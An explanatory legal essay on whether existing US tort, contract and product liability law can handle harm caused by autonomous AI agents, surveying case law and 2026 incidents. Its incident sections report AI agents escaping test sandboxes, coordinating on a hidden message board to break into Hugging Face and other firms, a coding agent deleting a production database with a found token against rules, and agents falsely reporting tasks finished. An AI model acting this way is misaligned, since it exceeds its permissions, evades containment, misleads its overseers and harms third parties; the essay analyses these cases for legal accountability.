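# Can Existing Software Liability Law Handle Harm Caused by Autonomous AI Agents?

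## What does the claim that AI is "just software" mean for liability?

Software liability is the law on who pays when a computer program causes harm. The United States has no general software liability statute, so courts apply contract law and tort law (a tort is a civil wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which a court can order compensation). Each state has its own version of both, so the same accident can lead to different outcomes in different states. Software makers have seldom had to pay under these rules.

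AI agents test that record. An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that plans and carries out a series of actions with tools, such as a web browser, a company database or a payment account, without a person approving each one. An ordinary program deletes a file when someone presses a key, but an agent told to tidy a company's storage may delete the same file as the ninth step of a plan that nobody read. People who call AI "just software" usually mean that existing law can deal with such an event. But the phrase covers two quite different claims, and telling them apart requires knowing who is involved when an agent does damage and what a victim has to prove.

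### The parties

One agent often involves several companies. The model developer trains the AI model. The agent builder turns the model into a working tool by writing its standing instructions, connecting it to other programs and setting when it must stop and ask. Both are developers, and they may be the same company. A host supplies the computers on which the model or the agent runs. The deployer is the business that puts the agent to work or offers it to others, and it typically hands over the passwords and sets the spending limits. The user gives the agent its task. An outside victim, such as a firm whose server the agent broke into or a person whose records it emailed to a stranger, has no contract with any of them.

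The consultant Markus Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, gives an example of how these roles combine. A worker asks an agent to deal with a customer complaint but wants only a draft reply. The deployer has connected the agent to customer records and outgoing email, and the builder has set it to send without confirmation. If the agent then sends private information, no single instruction explains the leak. Brinsa concludes that an investigator would have to find out who created the dangerous condition, who could reasonably have prevented the harm and what each party knew.

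### The routes to compensation

Whoever bought or licensed the agent can sue on the contract. The contract may include a warranty, which is a promise that the agent will meet some standard. State sales law also adds certain basic warranties to a sale of goods unless the seller disclaims them. An outside victim usually has no contract to sue on.

Negligence is liability for harm that results from a failure to take reasonable care, and it needs no contract. The victim has to prove a duty of care, a breach of that duty, causation and damage. Duty is seldom the obstacle where the harm is physical. As van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, explain, a company owes reasonable care to everyone whose person or property its activities foreseeably endanger. Breach is the argument over carelessness itself. One classic way to decide it is the Learned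 Hand test, which takes its name from an American judge. Leaving out a precaution is careless if

B < P × L,

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the harm without it and L the size of the loss. Suppose that $50,000 of testing would have removed a one-in-a-hundred chance of a $10 million loss. The expected loss was $100,000, so the developer should have paid for the testing. Courts also look at industry practice and safety statutes, and a company that ignored either is in a weak position. Causation links the carelessness to the harm, and a harm that nobody could have foreseen usually falls outside it. Damage, in the standard case, means injury to a person or to property.

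Product liability makes sellers and distributors of defective products liable for the injuries those products cause. Courts still disagree on whether software is a product. Where product liability applies, a victim can allege a manufacturing defect, meaning that one item was made incorrectly, like a bottle with a cracked neck. The maker is then liable however careful it was. A design defect is a flaw in the product's plan, which a victim usually shows by pointing to a safer feasible alternative. Since 1998, the Third Restatement, an influential guide for judges from the American Law Institute, has called for weighing a design's risks against its usefulness, which brings design claims close to negligence. A maker can also be liable for failing to warn of a danger.

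Herbosch (2025), in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, points out that most harmful outputs come from how the developer trained the model. Courts usually class such flaws as design defects, so the strict part of product liability rarely applies.

Strict liability means liability for harm without proof of carelessness. Outside product cases, it applies to abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a town or keeping wild animals. Courts weigh the size of the risk, how far care can reduce it, how common the activity is and its value to society. Van der Merwe and colleagues think that developing the most capable AI systems could conceivably qualify, since few firms do it and the risks may be unusually large. But they add that judges rarely extend the list of such activities, and seldom apply the rule to a dangerous object once it has left its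 maker's control. This second limit would seem to exclude any model that others download and run themselves.

### Why software makers have rarely paid

Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, describes an "implicit liability wall" around software. Most tort liability concerns physical harm, and a program is intangible. When a spreadsheet goes wrong, the victim typically loses money or time, and under the economic loss rule, tort law usually does not compensate purely financial loss. Contracts block many of the remaining claims, because software makers supply their programs "as is" and disclaim liability in licence terms that customers have little or no power to negotiate. Courts in the twentieth century threw out similar disclaimers for physical goods, but those for software have largely survived. A victim who overcomes these obstacles must still show what a careful programmer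 would have done, and lawyers have struggled to establish a standard of care for writing code.

Ball notes that no statute exempts software as such from liability. Section 230, a 1996 law, protects online services from being treated as the publisher of content that third parties post, but it does not cover software in general. Light liability is better understood as a result of the kind of harm software used to do, which was mostly financial and fell mostly on customers who had accepted a licence. An agent that breaks into a stranger's computers fits that pattern poorly, because the stranger never accepted a licence.

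Ball also sees gaps in software makers' protection from liability that have little to do with AI. Apple paid hundreds of millions of dollars in settlements and fines over its iPhone battery software. A federal appeals court allowed a suit to proceed against Snap over a filter that showed users how fast they were travelling, which plaintiffs linked to fatal car crashes.

### Two claims in one phrase

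"AI is just software" can be read as a claim about responsibility. On this ordinary-law reading, an agent is a tool and cannot owe anyone compensation, so ordinary law applies to the people and companies that made it, equipped it and set it going. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, stated this view forcefully in September 2026.

At a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September, Ferguson promised to resist "this anthropomorphizing of these tools" for as long as he is chairman, according to Brinsa. He argued that if someone tells a tool to do something and it does it, nobody would ask "what do we do about the tool?" Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, a column for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, adds that Ferguson thought new laws premature until product liability and consumer protection law had proved insufficient.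 Ferguson said that businesses using agents cannot abdicate responsibility when something goes wrong (PYMNTS, *FTC Chair Says Companies Cannot Blame AI Agents for Their Actions*, 2026). He also said that developers who instruct agents in security tests that end in hacks should be liable for the harm (Reuters, *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026). The FTC's industry-wide investigation became public five days after the Austin event.

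Ferguson also claimed that where AI companies had said a system slipped out of human control, the audit trails (logs of instructions and actions) later showed it doing what it had been told. That does not fit every case. Brinsa describes a coding agent that deleted a small company's production database in spring 2026, against the company's written safety rules and without being told to, using an access token it had found in an unrelated file. Ferguson's wider point about responsibility still holds, because the company and its suppliers had left the agent able to delete the database.

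Ferguson's remarks are not law, and his record suggests a narrower rule than the "just software" slogan. In 2024, as a commissioner, he dissented when the FTC acted against Rytr, a writing service whose tool could generate fake consumer reviews. He argued that the provider of a product with lawful and unlawful uses is responsible only if it knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will use it illegally. The FTC cancelled its order against Rytr in December 2025, under his chairmanship.

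Others besides Ferguson support applying existing law. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that safety is best guaranteed when "the creators are liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, 2026). Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, prefer liability law to new rules. Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, urges both enforcement of existing laws and new legislation (IANS, *AI self-policing proven failure*, 2026).

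"AI is just software" can also be read as an argument that AI developers should rarely have to pay for the harm their systems cause, because software makers rarely have. This is the light-liability reading.

A hypothetical case from van der Merwe and colleagues shows how much the two readings differ. A user tells a released AI model to make money, and it hacks into bank accounts, which neither the user nor the developer intended or predicted. On the ordinary-law reading, the owner of an emptied account can sue the developer, and the outcome depends on whether the developer should have foreseen this kind of conduct and guarded against it. Van der Merwe and colleagues find it plausible that the developer would be liable. On the light-liability reading, the developer points to terms of use that put the risk on the user, and to a tradition of leaving financial loss out of tort. The account owner,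 who never agreed to any terms, bears the loss unless the user can be made to pay.

A politician who wants lawsuits to replace regulation needs "just software" to mean, in practice, that ordinary law applies to AI. If the legal barriers that have protected software also block these suits, developers face neither regulation nor damages.

Since a machine cannot be liable, the ordinary-law reading may leave no one liable for harm an agent causes. Ordinary law bases liability on a careless act, a defective product or, for many wrongs, intent, and the victim may be unable to prove any of these. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, raises the case of an agent whose conduct would be criminal if a person had done it. Stanciuc quotes Weil as saying that even then "no one could be liable under current law". The main US hacking statute, for example, requires proof of intent.

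### The main positions

Herbosch, a law professor at KU Leuven in Belgium, would keep existing law and make small adjustments. The developer chooses the training data, the design and the safeguards, so it can usually prevent harm at the lowest cost. A user who understands a tool's limits and relies on it anyway, such as a doctor who treats a patient on a chatbot's word alone, should be responsible for that choice. Herbosch would extend to AI the "loss of chance" rule from medical malpractice: if there is a 40 per cent chance that carelessness caused a $100,000 loss, the victim recovers $40,000. He would also treat poor training data as a manufacturing defect, making the developer strictly liable. This second adjustment is larger than it sounds, because he thinks most harmful outputs come from training. His examples, the doctor and the self-driving car, involve tools doing the job that someone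 chose them for, and he confines his conclusion to present-day agents. He published in December 2025, before the agent break-ins that came to light from July 2026.

Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that even adjusting the law by statute is usually a mistake. He argues that general rules on tort, contract and crime have absorbed new technologies before and can absorb AI, while laws written for one technology age badly and tend to favour the large companies that help to shape them. His case studies include the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the hacking statute whose intent requirement now causes trouble with agents. But relying on general rules is slow, because judges can adapt them only when cases reach them. Van der Merwe and colleagues observe that most viable tort claims settle first and that the rest can take years, sometimes decades.

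Ketan Ramakrishnan, who co-wrote that article with two others, argues that negligence law already covers AI developers and that legislation could make it work better. The standard can also rise without new statutes as the industry settles on safety practices, because courts treat a departure from them as strong evidence of carelessness. The three co-authors recognize that a victim may never learn that an AI system was involved, and that damages are limited by what the company can pay. If forced to choose, they would probably take regulation over tort law.

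Weil goes further and favours strict liability for AI developers. Under the Learned Hand test, a victim who cannot see inside a developer's testing programme has little hope of proving the burden of precautions (B) or the probability of harm (P). Strict liability removes the need to prove either. A developer that pays for every harm also has a reason to look for precautions that no court or regulator has thought of. The main argument against strict liability is that it could keep useful but imperfect tools off the market. Herbosch notes that society gains from early versions of a technology through the better versions that follow, while developers and users capture only part of that gain.

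Others would protect developers. Ball wants to keep traditional software's protection from liability but doubts that AI's protection can or should last, so his proposals attach conditions to it. A developer might receive a safe harbour from suits by accepting a central regulator or following industry best practices. In a more adventurous proposal, AI systems might negotiate a contract for each commercial use of an agent, with terms for compensating bystanders, and developers who took part would be shielded from tort claims. Ball concedes that such contracts would not suit catastrophic risks. One reader of Hyperdimensional replied that contract was beside the point, because the hard case is a careless developer and an injured stranger with no contract between them. In that case, a shield leaves the loss with the stranger, who could have done far less than the developer to prevent it.

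## What harm have autonomous agents caused so far?

In 2026, AI agents began to harm people and companies that had no connection to them. Most known cases come from security tests in which a developer's own agents entered other companies' computers. A few come from agents doing ordinary work for a customer.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. On 16 July 2026, it announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous agent had entered part of its systems over a weekend. The company did not know whose agent it was. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models had done this during its test of their hacking ability.

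The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each, an agent must exploit a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access. It ran them without some of its products' safeguards to measure the most they could do. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of its models had ever solved any of 198 of these tasks. Agents that were stuck found ways to leave messages for one another and to reach the internet, then searched other companies' systems for answers.

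Hugging Face lost control of a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. It had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and bring in outside forensic specialists, but it found no tampering with its public models. OpenAI later said that its agents had run code on dozens of Hugging Face servers, and that some had copied private test data into a public dataset. The agents also used four accounts on four other services, according to OpenAI, and took over an application belonging to a customer of Modal, another cloud company. None of these reports includes an estimate of the cost.

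No person approved the break-in. OpenAI calls the agents' conduct "dangerous actions that no human directed". One agent wrote in its reasoning that it should not do unauthorized harm to real infrastructure, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on the shared message board and set a six-minute deadline.

OpenAI staff had seen warning signs, however. In late May, a team noticed an agent using the message board and reaching the internet. On 5 July, after agents had overloaded a shared server, the security team opened an incident, rebuilt the server and let the tests resume. OpenAI says the leaders handling that incident did not know about the message board. A negligence claim would probably depend on what happened in these weeks, because it affects what OpenAI should have foreseen.

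Published counts of agents and days differ because they measure different things. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarizes what two research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, found in about 1,300 transcripts. Between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents used the message board, and 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. An internal OpenAI research model accounted for most of the activity, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for roughly 5 per cent. *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (Axios, 2026) gives a looser count of "thousands" of agents exchanging more than 70,000 messages. Hugging Face, which observed the attack as its target, described a single agent framework.

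Hugging Face estimates that the agents spent about two and a half days inside its systems. The roughly 17,600 actions it recovered span four and a half days, from 9 to 13 July, presumably because they include preparation. OpenAI's chronology is much longer, running from a stray message on 12 May to 19 July, when the company noticed that agents were at work inside its own research network.

Later disclosures involved more third parties. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reported that agents had turned the wiki into a message board and that OpenAI had kept quiet about it for weeks. Two days later, Nolan (2026) reported that, according to researchers, the agents had reached at least 12 more websites (*OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*). On 25 September, OpenAI disclosed that its models had also read public information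 on two Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) websites and taken public Census Bureau data (Huamani and Burke, 2026, *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*). It found no changes to SEC data and no access to accounts.

The research lab Transluce found a crude and unsuccessful attempt to hack a website of the Education Department's civil rights office, made by agents that appeared to come from OpenAI. The department found no effect on its website or databases. Transluce also found activity aimed at the Justice and Commerce Departments and at state websites in California, Maryland, Illinois, Texas and New York, though it could not clearly trace some of this activity to OpenAI. The activity is evidence of how widely the agents ranged, but an agency that lost nothing would have little to claim in tort.

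### Security tests at other developers

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes three cases in which its Claude models entered real organizations' systems. In August Anthropic found a fourth case in transcripts that its first search had missed, and a much wider search then found no others as serious. All four happened in tests built by one outside contractor, the security firm Irregular. In each test, the model was told to find a secret on a fictional company's network and that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given it access.

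- In January 2026 an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 entered third parties' systems after it was unable to abort its task.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. In four separate runs it reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic's later assessment added that it had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- Claude Mythos 5 published harmful code in a public software library. The code was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company that the model had never targeted, and the model went on to enter that company's systems.
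- An internal research model, unable to reach its fictional target, looked through roughly 9,000 others and entered one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

Anthropic reran the last case from various points in the transcript, and the model usually kept attacking, so its original decision to stop may have been luck. The runs took about 10 to 34 hours of active work, with no human messages between the model's actions, so nobody approved any harmful step. The two organizations that Anthropic reached before its July disclosure had not noticed the intrusions.

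Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July it considered them closer to an operational failure, because the models had been given false information about where they were operating. By September it was calling the conduct misaligned, because the models had discounted evidence that their targets were real and had recklessly continued. The difference matters to a victim because an operational failure points towards whoever configured the test, whereas reckless conduct by the model points towards the company that trained it. Anthropic also found that the filters it ships with Claude Fable 5, a later model, would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth, which is useful evidence for anyone arguing that a precaution existed.

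Irregular's tests also led to incidents at other developers. On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) reported that, in a case separate from Hugging Face, one of its models mistook a real website for its fictional target and operated the site with credentials it found. The next day, Meta confirmed that one of its models had hacked another company during a test (Reuters, 2026). Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* identifies the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and says it altered the victim's internal systems. Willison (2026) notes that Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems in an Irregular test in May, which Google has confirmed.

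The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before and after release, had the same problem after it deliberately gave agents live internet access in late July. AISI's *Incident Report* describes "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". OpenAI says its own model was responsible for two of the 19 events AISI identified, and another developer's models for the rest. The instructions listed several systems as off limits but did not explain how the agents could use the internet.

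Ferguson claims that the logs show AI systems doing what someone told them to do. That fits Irregular's tests fairly well, because the instructions ordered an attack and nobody had specified where it should stop. It fits the Hugging Face case less well, because OpenAI had tried to keep its agents off the internet and they reached it anyway.

### Agents at ordinary work

In the deletion that Brinsa describes, PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses, lost its production database in April 2026. According to its founder, Jer Crane, the coding tool Cursor, running on a Claude model, was doing a routine programming task when it deleted the database and its backups at the hosting company, Railway, with a single command. Nobody at PocketOS approved the command. The deletion also harmed the rental businesses that kept their bookings in PocketOS, although none of them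 had chosen the agent.

In a much smaller case from Australia, a customer's booking agent reportedly got its user into a full class by removing another customer. If the user asked only for a booking, then, as with the break-ins, no person chose the harm.

In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), Natalie Shapira and colleagues deliberately looked for such failures. They gave agents email accounts, a chat service, file storage, lasting memory and the ability to run commands. Twenty AI researchers then interacted with the agents for two weeks, some as ordinary users and some as attackers. The eleven case studies include agents that obeyed people who were not their owners, disclosed sensitive information and took destructive actions on their own machines. Several agents also reported a task as finished when it was not. This weakens the usual safeguard of leaving a person in charge, since that person may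 be relying on a false report. The study took place in a laboratory and the researchers selected the cases, so it shows that these failures can happen but gives little evidence of how often they do.

### What had been sold, and who had a contract

A victim's legal options depend on two facts. Product liability falls on sellers and distributors, so it matters whether the agent had reached the market or was still with its developer. Contract claims, and the disclaimers that limit them, depend on whether the victim had an agreement with anyone in the supply chain.

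| Case | Sold, or used internally? | Did the victim have a contract in the chain? |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Used internally; OpenAI never meant to release the main model | None covering the test |
| Irregular's tests (Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI) | Under test at a contractor | None known |
| AISI's test | Under test at a government institute | None known |
| PocketOS | Sold | Yes, with its suppliers |
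| PocketOS's customers | Sold to PocketOS | Only with PocketOS |
| Australian booking | In a customer's hands | At most with the class provider |

In the break-ins, the agent had not been sold and the victim had not agreed to any terms. No licence therefore limits the victim's claims, but there may be no sale on which to base a product claim. The contractor tests are harder to classify, because giving a model to a testing firm is neither an ordinary sale nor purely internal use. PocketOS, by contrast, has companies it can sue under contract, but it is also bound by the terms it accepted.

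In the booking case, a commercially available agent harmed someone who had no dealings with its maker. The harm was trivial, but such cases will probably become more common as more people use agents to deal with strangers.

The public record is also lopsided. Developers found most of the break-ins by searching their own transcripts and chose to publish the results. A business whose purchased agent has harmed a customer has less reason to investigate or publish, so the small number of reported ordinary commercial cases is weak evidence that such cases are rare.

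### Official responses and lawsuits

Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew that OpenAI was responsible. No person intended the break-ins, so whether they were crimes depends largely on whose intention counts.

Members of Congress have mostly written letters. Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) told Meta in August that testing "misconfigurations" were unacceptable and called for federal standards on testing, containment and disclosure. Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) wrote to OpenAI on 9 September about reports that it had restricted independent auditing. Greenblatt confirms that the terms of the METR and Redwood inquiry excluded the extent of the security breach and the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards. Outsiders therefore know about the damage mainly from OpenAI and Hugging Face. Representative Casar's office complained that OpenAI had still not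 said how often its internal models had exceeded their authority in the past year, or whether it had shared information about the incident with any government agency.

The FTC's investigation, which became public on 30 September, covers Anthropic and OpenAI, among others. State attorneys general can bring similar cases under their own consumer protection laws. These cases can lead to penalties and orders to change conduct, but they would not determine what a company like Hugging Face can recover for itself.

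The disclosures that OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face published between July and September mention no lawsuit by a victim. Hugging Face seems an unlikely plaintiff because its chief executive, Clem Delangue, publicly thanked OpenAI for its collaboration, and OpenAI gave the company special access to its models for defensive work. Other victims may not have known they had anything to sue over until a developer told them about the break-in. Anthropic has withheld most of its transcripts to protect the affected organizations, so outsiders cannot judge how much those organizations lost.

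## Do courts treat software as a product?

No victim of the 2026 break-ins appears to have sued, so judges have not had to decide whether the agents involved were products. The classification would matter because a victim can bring a product liability claim without a contract and sometimes without proving carelessness, whereas a claim over a service usually requires proof that someone was careless. Licence disclaimers also generally do not stop a product claim for physical injury.

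Many courts start from section 19 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, a 1998 guide for judges. It defines a product as "tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption". Other things, such as electricity, count as products if their distribution and use are "sufficiently analogous" to those of tangible property. Services are not products, even when a business sells them.

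The Restatement is only a guide, and some state legislatures have defined "product" more narrowly. *From Code to Courtroom* (Berbari and Laws) cites Tennessee's statute, which covers "any tangible object or goods produced", and Ohio's, which covers only tangible personal property. Judges in those states have little room to treat software as a product.

### Charts, mushrooms and a risk score

Courts had to classify harmful information long before AI. Several treated aeronautical charts as products, so the publisher of an inaccurate chart could be strictly liable for a crash. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, reasoned that the charts were mass-produced and reached pilots without individual tailoring, according to *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (Sharkey, 2024).

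The Ninth Circuit, another federal appeals court, reached the opposite result in *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991). Two people had become severely ill after eating mushrooms they had picked with the help of *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*, and they sued its publisher. The court held that a book's paper and print may be a product but its ideas are not. It compared an aeronautical chart to a compass, a technical tool that people use directly, and the mushroom guide to a book on how to use a compass. The judges added in passing that software that fails to produce the result it was designed for might also be a product.

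The distinction between charts and books is weak, since a pilot uses a chart much as a forager uses a field guide. Other courts have still reached the same result as *Winter*, rejecting product claims over travel guides, nursing textbooks and diet books.

In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), the Third Circuit reached a similar result for an algorithm. New Jersey judges used a risk score, the Public Safety Assessment, to help decide whom to release before trial. A man released under this system allegedly murdered someone days later, and the victim's mother sued the foundation behind the score. The Third Circuit held that the score was not a product because it was neither tangible nor commercially distributed. It also held that information and recommendations are not products, partly because strict liability for spreading ideas would raise free-speech problems.

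Judges also treated websites and apps as services. Berbari and Laws cite rulings to that effect on Amazon's site and Airbnb's app. The law firm Reed Smith summarizes the usual reasons: software is intangible, customers often license it instead of buying it, and its failures look more like poor service or a broken contract than a manufacturing flaw.

Some judges had begun to treat software as a product by the early 2020s. In *Brookes v. Lyft* (2022), a driver for the ride-hailing company hit a pedestrian, who blamed the app for making drivers look away from the road to answer its prompts. A Florida trial court held that the app was a product because the claim concerned a defect in the app, not an idea it expressed. In 2024 a federal court in Kansas let a passenger bring a product liability claim over Lyft's driver checks, which had approved an applicant whose photograph did not match his licence.

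### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The leading ruling on AI is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Judge Anne Conway issued it on a motion to dismiss, a stage at which courts assume the plaintiff's allegations are true.

Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, began using Character.AI, an app for chatting with invented characters, in April 2023. Garcia alleges that he became addicted within a couple of months and came to believe he was in love with a character based on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. His parents took away his phone in February 2024. Five days later he found it and told the character that he could "come home right now". It urged him to, and moments later he took his own life.

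Garcia sued Character Technologies, which makes the app, along with its two founders and Google, where the founders had worked on an earlier chatbot model. The companies argued that Character.AI was a service, so product liability could not apply. Judge Conway treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about "ideas or expressions within the app". Garcia's design complaints were that the app did not check users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or block indecent content, and made its characters imitate human habits such as stuttering.

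Many of Garcia's other allegations concerned what the characters said about sex and suicide. Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations "were only possible" because of the alleged design defects. That link is easy to plead, since almost any bad output can be traced to a missing safeguard. A later court could use the same reasoning to allow most claims about content, or could decide that it erases Conway's distinction between design and content.

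The companies argued that the First Amendment barred every claim, because the chatbot's output was speech that users had a right to receive. Conway agreed that Character Technologies could invoke its users' rights, but at that stage she was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech. The companies had compared the app to video games and social media without explaining why "words strung together by an LLM" (a large language model) express anything. They could have raised the argument again with more evidence.

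Conway also allowed claims for negligence, failure to warn and deceptive trade practices, but dismissed one for intentional infliction of emotional distress. She let Garcia pursue a claim that Google had aided and abetted the sale of a defective product. Garcia alleged that Google's own research had revealed the dangers and that Google had supplied computing services tailored to the startup's needs. Conway contrasted this with a Supreme Court case in which terrorists had used Twitter as anyone else could. A cloud company that offers the same service to every customer would therefore be harder to sue over what an agent did on its machines.

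No appeals court reviewed the ruling. Conway refused in July 2025 to let the companies appeal early, and the case later settled. The website AI Productivity reported that Character.AI agreed in January 2026 to settle suits over harm to teenagers, and said that a settlement sets no precedent. Other judges may find *Garcia* persuasive, but they don't have to follow it.

The law professor Eric Goldman, a critic of such suits, thinks they may be giving plaintiffs false hope. He also raises the possibility that plaintiffs' lawyers will "overrun and extinguish the AI industry" (*Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog).

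### The social-media verdict

Conway acknowledged in *Garcia* that courts were split on whether social-media sites are products. Lawsuits claiming that social media addicts children are in two groups, one in California's state courts and one in federal court, and in 2023 the judges reached different answers to that question.

In Los Angeles, state judge Carolyn Kuhl held that social-media platforms are not products, but she let the negligence claims continue. According to Sharkey, Kuhl thought that product liability assumes "a static thing", whereas each user's experience of a platform is different. The federal judge in Oakland examined the platforms feature by feature, including age checks, screen-time limits and obstacles to deleting an account. She held that several of these features resembled tangible products closely enough for product claims to proceed.

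The first of these suits to reach a jury was tried in Kuhl's court. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old known as K.G.M., said that the design of Instagram and YouTube had addicted her as a child and damaged her mental health. TikTok and Snap settled with her before the trial. On 25 March 2026, the jury found Meta and Google negligent. It awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, holding Meta 70 per cent responsible and YouTube 30 per cent, according to K.G.M.'s lawyers (Lanier Law Firm, *Jury Orders $3 Million in Punitive Damages Against Meta and YouTube*). Meta therefore owes $4.2 million and Google $1.8 million.

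On 9 June, Kuhl denied Google and Meta a new trial (Insurance Journal, *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case*, 2026). She found that Section 230 does not address design choices and noted that the jury had been told not to consider content. Meta disagreed, saying the plaintiff's theory was an improper way around Section 230 and the First Amendment (The American Bazaar, *Google and Meta denied new trial in social media addiction lawsuit*, 2026).

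The jury found negligence, and the judge had already ruled that platforms are not products. The verdict is evidence that a software company can be held liable for careless design without any court calling its software a product. Lawyers at Epstein Becker Green, a US firm, overstated the result when they wrote that a jury had now "applied product liability logic to algorithmic design".

Plaintiffs can also sue under consumer protection law, which does not require a court to classify software as a product. The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading consumers about the safety of its platforms (Michigan Public, *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million*, 2026). In the federal litigation, the Oakland judge cleared a Kentucky school district's case for trial in February. More than 1,000 other districts have filed similar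 claims.

### The pending chatbot suits

After 16-year-old Adam Raine died by suicide, his parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025, claiming wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. In February 2026 the California courts grouped their case with eleven others against OpenAI. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and supplied information about self-harm (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026).

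The group of cases is officially named "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases". *AI-Based Technologies and Products Liability Law* (McWaters and Stubblefield, 2026) cites the name as a sign that courts are willing to accept the product argument, but this is weak evidence because an order grouping similar cases only decides that one judge should manage them together. *Raine* is still pending, apparently without a ruling on whether ChatGPT is a product. Four more plaintiffs filed in San Francisco on 14 October, and the advocacy group behind their suits expects them to join the same proceeding.

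A federal case, *Lyons v. OpenAI*, also includes a strict liability claim. In April 2026, the judge refused OpenAI's request to dismiss or pause the case in favour of the state proceedings. He could therefore rule separately on whether the software is a product, and his answer could differ from the state courts'.

*Gavalas v. Google*, filed in federal court in California on 4 March 2026, appears to be the first wrongful-death suit over Google's Gemini chatbot. The family of Jonathan Gavalas, a Florida man who died by suicide, claims negligence and defective design, and says Google put engagement ahead of safety (AI Law Wiki, *Gavalas v Google LLC*). The court scheduled a first case-management conference for June, with no reported ruling on the merits since then.

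*Nippon Life v. OpenAI*, in federal court in Illinois, involves a purely financial loss. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) sets out the insurer's account. Graciela Dela Torre had settled a disability claim and signed a release. When her lawyer told her that she could not reopen the case, she showed ChatGPT their correspondence and asked whether he had "gaslit" her, and it said he had. She dismissed her lawyers and used ChatGPT to write the documents for two lawsuits with more than 60 filings, including one with an invented citation. Nippon accuses OpenAI of interfering with the settlement, assisting an abuse of the courts and practising law without a licence.

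OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that ChatGPT is a tool and cannot have the knowledge or intent that these wrongs require. Nippon replied that under traditional product liability a company is responsible for its tool. The case was still pending in October 2026. A developer that defends its AI system as a mere tool makes it sound more like a product. Character Technologies avoided this problem in *Garcia* by calling its app a service. But that invites comparison with the professionals who normally provide the service, and Nippon makes that comparison in its licensing claim.

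State governments have brought the suits that come closest to addressing agents. On 14 October, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, mainly alleging that it had falsely claimed its products were safe. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states also raise the danger of "rogue" agents committing computer crimes, and cite OpenAI's own statements about Hugging Face. Iowa has added a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. A ruling on that count could be the first to assess such testing, although a state's claim differs from a victim's claim for losses.

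### Hosted, custom-built and mass-market agents

Courts originally kept services out of strict liability to protect people who sell their judgement, such as doctors, accountants and travel agents. One California court defined a service as "no more than direct human action or human performance". A judge assesses that performance by asking whether it was reasonable, but can assess a product's defects by examining the product itself.

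Other courts have considered how the seller does business. A federal court in Hawaii held that scuba lessons were not a product, partly because the operator marketed them to a small group rather than the general public. An Ohio court held that a one-off swimming pool was not a product because the builder could not spread the cost of accidents over many sales. The Restatement similarly treats mass-market software as a good and custom software as a service.

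On this approach, an agent that thousands of customers buy in the same form is the easiest to call a product. The coding tool that deleted PocketOS's database is an example. Customers give it different instructions, but that doesn't stop it being a product, just as a car is a product even though its drivers make different journeys.

Hosting makes it harder to argue that an AI agent is a product. Most customers never receive a copy of the agent. It runs on the supplier's machines, and the supplier can change it overnight, so it looks like a continuing service. Older rulings on websites also favor the supplier. But people could use Character.AI through a web browser, and the social-media platforms in the federal case ran on their owners' servers, yet neither judge treated hosting as decisive. European Union law now explicitly makes hosting irrelevant to whether software is a product.

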